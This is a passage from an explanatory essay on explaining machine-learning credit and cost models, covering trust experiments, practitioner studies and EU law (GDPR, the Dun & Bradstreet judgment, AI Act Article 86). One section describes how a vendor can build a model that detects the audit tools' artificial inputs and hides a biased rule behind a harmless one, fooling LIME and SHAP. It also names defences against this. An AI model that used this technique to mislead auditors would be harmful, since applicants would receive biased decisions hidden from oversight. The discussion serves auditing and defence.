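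A loan officer gets very little feedback of this kind. A borrower may take years to default, and by then the officer will have forgotten the explanation. She also never finds out whether the applicants she refused would have repaid. A bank could partly make up for this by training officers on old loans whose outcomes it knows.

### Trust without prediction

A bank's officers may also make the opposite mistake and ignore a good model. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, and it often persists even when people know the algorithm does better than they do. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested whether an interpretable model would help. They asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time, with a bonus for accuracy. The model was additive, and half the participants saw its curves, which describe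 it exactly. Everyone learned that its average error was 80 bicycles.

Before they started, 180 of the participants had to decide whether to use the model. Of those who had seen the curves, 63.9 per cent chose it, compared with 60.2 per cent of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Letting participants change the model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles had a much larger effect, raising the share who chose the model from 51.1 to 73.9 per cent.

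One limit of the study is that people saw the curves only once, before they knew that they would have to make a choice, and may not have studied them. Bohlen and colleagues also calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to detect a small effect of the curves on accuracy. Still, being free to adjust predictions taught people nothing about how the model works, yet it increased reliance far more than an exact description of the model did. The remaining 100 participants could change the model's predictions as much as they liked, but their average error was 100 bicycles, well above the model's stated 80.

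Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, developed a method for producing misleading explanations of a black-box model and tested it on domain experts. These explanations led the experts to trust a model that they should have distrusted.

A made-up credit model shows how this can happen. Suppose the model refuses people because of their nationality. The vendor searches for a rule that never mentions nationality but usually gives the same result, and finds "refuse anyone who has lived at their address for less than two years". Recent immigrants have often moved recently, so the rule has high fidelity without being faithful. An officer who learned it would predict the model very well, and might think the reason sensible and so trust the model. Both parts of the first claim would then hold, but her trust would be unwarranted because it would be based on a reason the model doesn't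 use.

A vendor can also deceive a bank that produces its own explanations. LIME and SHAP query a model mostly on artificial inputs, many of which don't look like real applicants. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, took advantage of this by building a model from three parts:

- a biased rule, such as one that decides by sex
- a harmless rule that uses some unrelated feature
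- a detector that has learned to tell real records from artificial ones

The model applies the biased rule when the detector classifies a record as real, and the harmless rule otherwise. Real applicants therefore get biased decisions, while LIME and SHAP mostly receive the harmless rule's outputs and show the unrelated feature as important. The usual accuracy test doesn't reveal the trick either, because it uses only real records and doesn't assess the reasons for the outputs.

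Researchers have since proposed several defences. One is to draw the artificial inputs from a statistical model of the bank's own applicants, so that they are realistic enough to escape the detector. This works only as well as the statistical model does, and a vendor could train a better detector. Another is to compare the model's outputs on artificial inputs with its outputs on the most similar real records, since a model with a hidden switch will treat the two differently. An auditor can also avoid artificial inputs, as Rawal and colleagues do with AXE. But because AXE can confuse correlated features, an auditor using it might accept the vendor's explanation about addresses in the example of the hidden nationality rule.

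The danger comes mainly from vendors who keep their models secret, since a bank that builds its own model has little reason to fool itself. Anyone who could read a deceptive model's code would find the detector and the two rules. A model-agnostic method needs only inputs and outputs, so a bank can use it on a secret model, but the vendor can design that model to produce misleading explanations.

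## What practitioners choose and what the law asks for

Two recent studies asked people who choose models at work how much they care about performance and about being able to explain a model. Neither tested whether explanations let anyone predict a model, so the studies are evidence only of what people want from explanations.

### Cost estimates at a carmaker

In *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models*, Hammann and Wouters (2025) asked 40 cost experts at a German carmaker to choose one of three models for a task based on their own job. The experts had to imagine that planners had changed the design of a car still in development, for example its panoramic roof, and that they needed a model to estimate the new cost. They had over ten years' work experience on average, but most knew little about machine learning. The models were linear regression, gradient boosting (the black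 box of the three) and case-based reasoning, which works from the costs of the most similar past products.

Hammann and Wouters measured each model's error on the company's records and showed the experts the results. The experts rated the models from 1 to 7.

| Model | Measured error (normalised) | Rated accuracy | Rated explainability | Share of choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case-based reasoning | 13.84 | 3.25 | 6.69 | 27% |
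| Linear regression | 10.96 | 4.58 | 6.08 | 47% |
| Gradient boosting | 8.77 | 5.85 | 2.67 | 26% |

The experts passed over the most accurate model in about three quarters of cases, although its error was 20 per cent lower than linear regression's. Regression may have been the favourite because its explainability rating was only 0.6 points below that of case-based reasoning, while boosting's was 3.4 points below regression's.

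The experts clearly perceived a trade-off, but this is weak evidence that one exists in general. Hammann and Wouters picked these three models because they expected them to fall in this order, and they told the experts how accurate each one was before asking them to rate its accuracy. They also didn't compare the boosted model with and without a LIME or SHAP explanation, and such a model-agnostic explanation might have changed some experts' minds.

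Each expert went through 16 scenarios that varied five circumstances. In each one, the expert also marked on a ten-point scale whether accuracy (1) or explainability (10) mattered more. The average was 5.68, barely above the midpoint of 5.5. Hammann and Wouters expected explainability to matter more when the task was more uncertain, because people then question an estimate more. The results mostly agreed:

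| Circumstance | Shift towards explainability |
| --- | --- |
| Estimated cost is 20 per cent over target, not 5 | 0.93 |
| Production is 66 months away, not 45 | 0.91 |
| The project is unpredictable | 0.41 |
| The estimate covers the whole car, not one assembly | 0.29 (could be chance) |

The fifth circumstance, whether the car had a predecessor, made no significant difference. When Hammann and Wouters inferred the experts' priorities from the models they chose, only the first two of these effects remained significant. The experts were apparently firmer about explainability when asked about it than when choosing a model. Their choices were also hypothetical, and nobody had to defend the resulting estimate.

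The experts' comments show that many wanted explanations because they expected to have to answer other people's questions. One said that "everyone would ask why" if a car cost €10 more than its predecessor. Shapley values need a reference input that the method can't supply, and here the predecessor provides it. With linear regression, the expert can multiply each weight by the difference between the two cars in that feature, and the results add up to the €10. For the boosted model, SHAP could divide up the same difference, with the predecessor as the reference. An attribution suits this task well because the expert already knows both estimates and doesn't have to predict anything.

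Accuracy still limited which methods the experts would accept. One expert rejected case-based reasoning for single assemblies because an error of roughly 20 per cent was far too large. Another preferred boosting for unpredictable projects, where it could quickly estimate the cost of many alternative designs. All the experts worked for one company, which had little experience of machine learning and paid for the study.

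### Interviews in finance

Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, interviewed 20 people who worked with AI at banks, vendors, consultancies and other financial firms. Between April and November 2025, they asked each person to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, and to explain the order. They used the rankings to start a conversation and calculated no statistics from them. This was sensible, since some people ranked compliance low only because they took it for granted.

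The interviewees generally thought a system had to be accurate and compliant before anyone would consider using it. Whether people then adopted it depended on how easy it was to understand. One developer said that if he couldn't communicate what he was doing, "no one will consume it". Computation and speed also set practical limits. Another developer pointed out that searching for counterfactual explanations takes a lot of computation when the model is big.

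Evite and colleagues conclude that there is no simple trade-off between accuracy and explainability in finance. But some interviewees were willing to give up a little accuracy for a model easier to understand, so accuracy can't be strictly non-negotiable. Practitioners seem to treat accuracy as a threshold and, among models that meet it, prefer one they can explain. The carmaker's experts seem to have chosen in much the same way. For a bank that chooses this way, an additive model's higher error matters only if it puts the model below the threshold.

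Regulation affects where that threshold lies and which models a bank considers. Two people at one bank said that European supervisors don't allow black boxes in decision-making. By contrast, the developer who worried about communication described a black-box credit model in Asia that used data such as app logins and cash-machine withdrawals. He said it had increased the bank's credit card base by 40 per cent. Nobody checked these accounts. Evite and colleagues warn that interviews can miss abandoned projects, and they recruited interviewees largely through their own contacts, mostly in Europe.

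The business team at the same developer's bank couldn't understand the SHAP plots he showed them because they were "so used to the regression coefficients". He had to sort the features' effects by hand into linear, inverse and complex ones. Another interviewee's firm uses a language model to turn Shapley values into readable text. This may help, but it adds a second possible source of error, since the text can misrepresent the values.

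Evite and colleagues contrast the developer's story with an experiment in which SHAP explanations increased finance managers' trust. The two are compatible, because explanations can raise trust without improving understanding. The story also suggests that some of what practitioners call explainability is familiarity. The cost experts rated linear regression far above boosting, but Herm and colleagues' medical students saw no such gap between linear regression and another black-box model.

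Data scientists have trouble with these displays too. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use SHAP and the plots of an additive model, and surveyed another 197. Participants often trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. The additive model's curves are exact, so poor approximation can't explain all of these mistakes. The study is six years old, but the finance interviews suggest the charts are still hard to read. Most of the practitioners Krishna and colleagues interviewed had often seen methods disagree, so practitioners also have to decide which chart to believe.

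### What a refused customer can ask for

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The leading judgment on how this applies to credit is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the EU.

The case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her it had given certain data about her equal weight. It also sent her a score that made her look very creditworthy. The explanation was easy to read, but it apparently didn't describe the assessment that had led to the refusal.

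An expert appointed by a court in Vienna proposed requiring the agency to give the customer the data it had used, the formula, the value it assigned to each of her details, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The agency would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. She could then, in principle, have recalculated her score, as Lipton's strict sense of simulatability requires.

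The Court of Justice of the EU set a different standard, holding that the customer has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company also can't refuse to explain a decision just because the calculations are complicated. The Court reasoned that people can't properly use their right to contest automated decisions if they don't understand the reasons for them.

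An interpretable model is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a lawful explanation. A bank that sent a refused applicant twenty curves to add up might fail the Court's test. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' results with the eight-feature formula support the Court's doubts about formulas, though the Court relied on the wording and purpose of the law, not on experiments.

The judgment also suggests that the Vienna court could find it enough to tell the customer to what extent different data would have changed the result. In the loan example, the bank could tell the applicant that he would have got the loan with a debt ratio of 30 per cent.

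This is close to counterfactual simulation, except that the applicant doesn't have to predict the answer. The bank supplies it by running its model on a changed file, which requires neither LIME nor SHAP.

The Court didn't say which changes a company has to report. A bank could tell the applicant about his debt ratio and leave out a change that would embarrass the bank, such as a different postcode. The judgment also doesn't require anyone to test whether customers understand the explanations, so a company could satisfy a court with an explanation that most people misread.

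The words "actually applied" require explanations to be faithful. A vendor that refused people because of their nationality couldn't lawfully explain its decisions by a rule about recent changes of address, however well that rule predicted them. An applicant is unlikely to discover the deception himself, but a company that claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret must now give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases.

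### The AI Act after the 2026 changes

The GDPR right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing, so it may not help an applicant if a loan officer genuinely makes the decision. (In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court counted a score as such a decision where a lender draws strongly on it.) The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a broader right in *Article 86* (current text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk). A person can ask an organisation that used a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where no other EU law already provides it. Recital 171, reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de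 Reya, refers to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output, so an officer's involvement doesn't rule out this right.

Credit assessment is one of the high-risk uses, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, changed some of the dates:

| Duty under the AI Act | Applies from |
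| --- | --- |
| Tell people when they are dealing with AI or certain AI-made content (Article 50) | 2 August 2026, with some later deadlines |
| Explain individual decisions on request (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 |
| Make credit models and similar high-risk systems transparent to their users and open to human oversight (Articles 13 and 14) | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |

The new regulation doesn't postpone Article 86, and the law firm Steptoe confirms that duties the regulation doesn't address keep their dates. But the right may have little effect on lending yet, because the regulation does postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems already in service before the new date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, these provisions leave the bank's present credit model outside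 Article 86 for now, and perhaps for as long as the bank keeps the design. The GDPR right doesn't depend on these dates.

The duties already in force under Article 50 concern disclosure. A bank has to make sure applicants know they are talking to a chatbot, but Article 50 doesn't require that the chatbot's account of its reasons be true.

Articles 13 and 14 come closest to what the loan officer needs. They require high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and they require that the people overseeing a system can override it. Together, these requirements nearly define appropriate reliance. To comply, a bank might add a SHAP chart to each recommendation, but the experiments give little reason to expect that its officers would then catch more of the model's mistakes.

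The European consumer organisation BEUC wants official guidelines on Article 86, and warns in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that without them the right could become "a purely formal obligation". It argues that the Court's reasoning about the GDPR should apply to Article 86 too. BEUC also wants explanations to help people recognise when a company has broken the law, for example by leaving out effective human oversight or failing to validate its system. Attributions and counterfactuals can't reveal such breaches, because they only describe how the model turns inputs into outputs.
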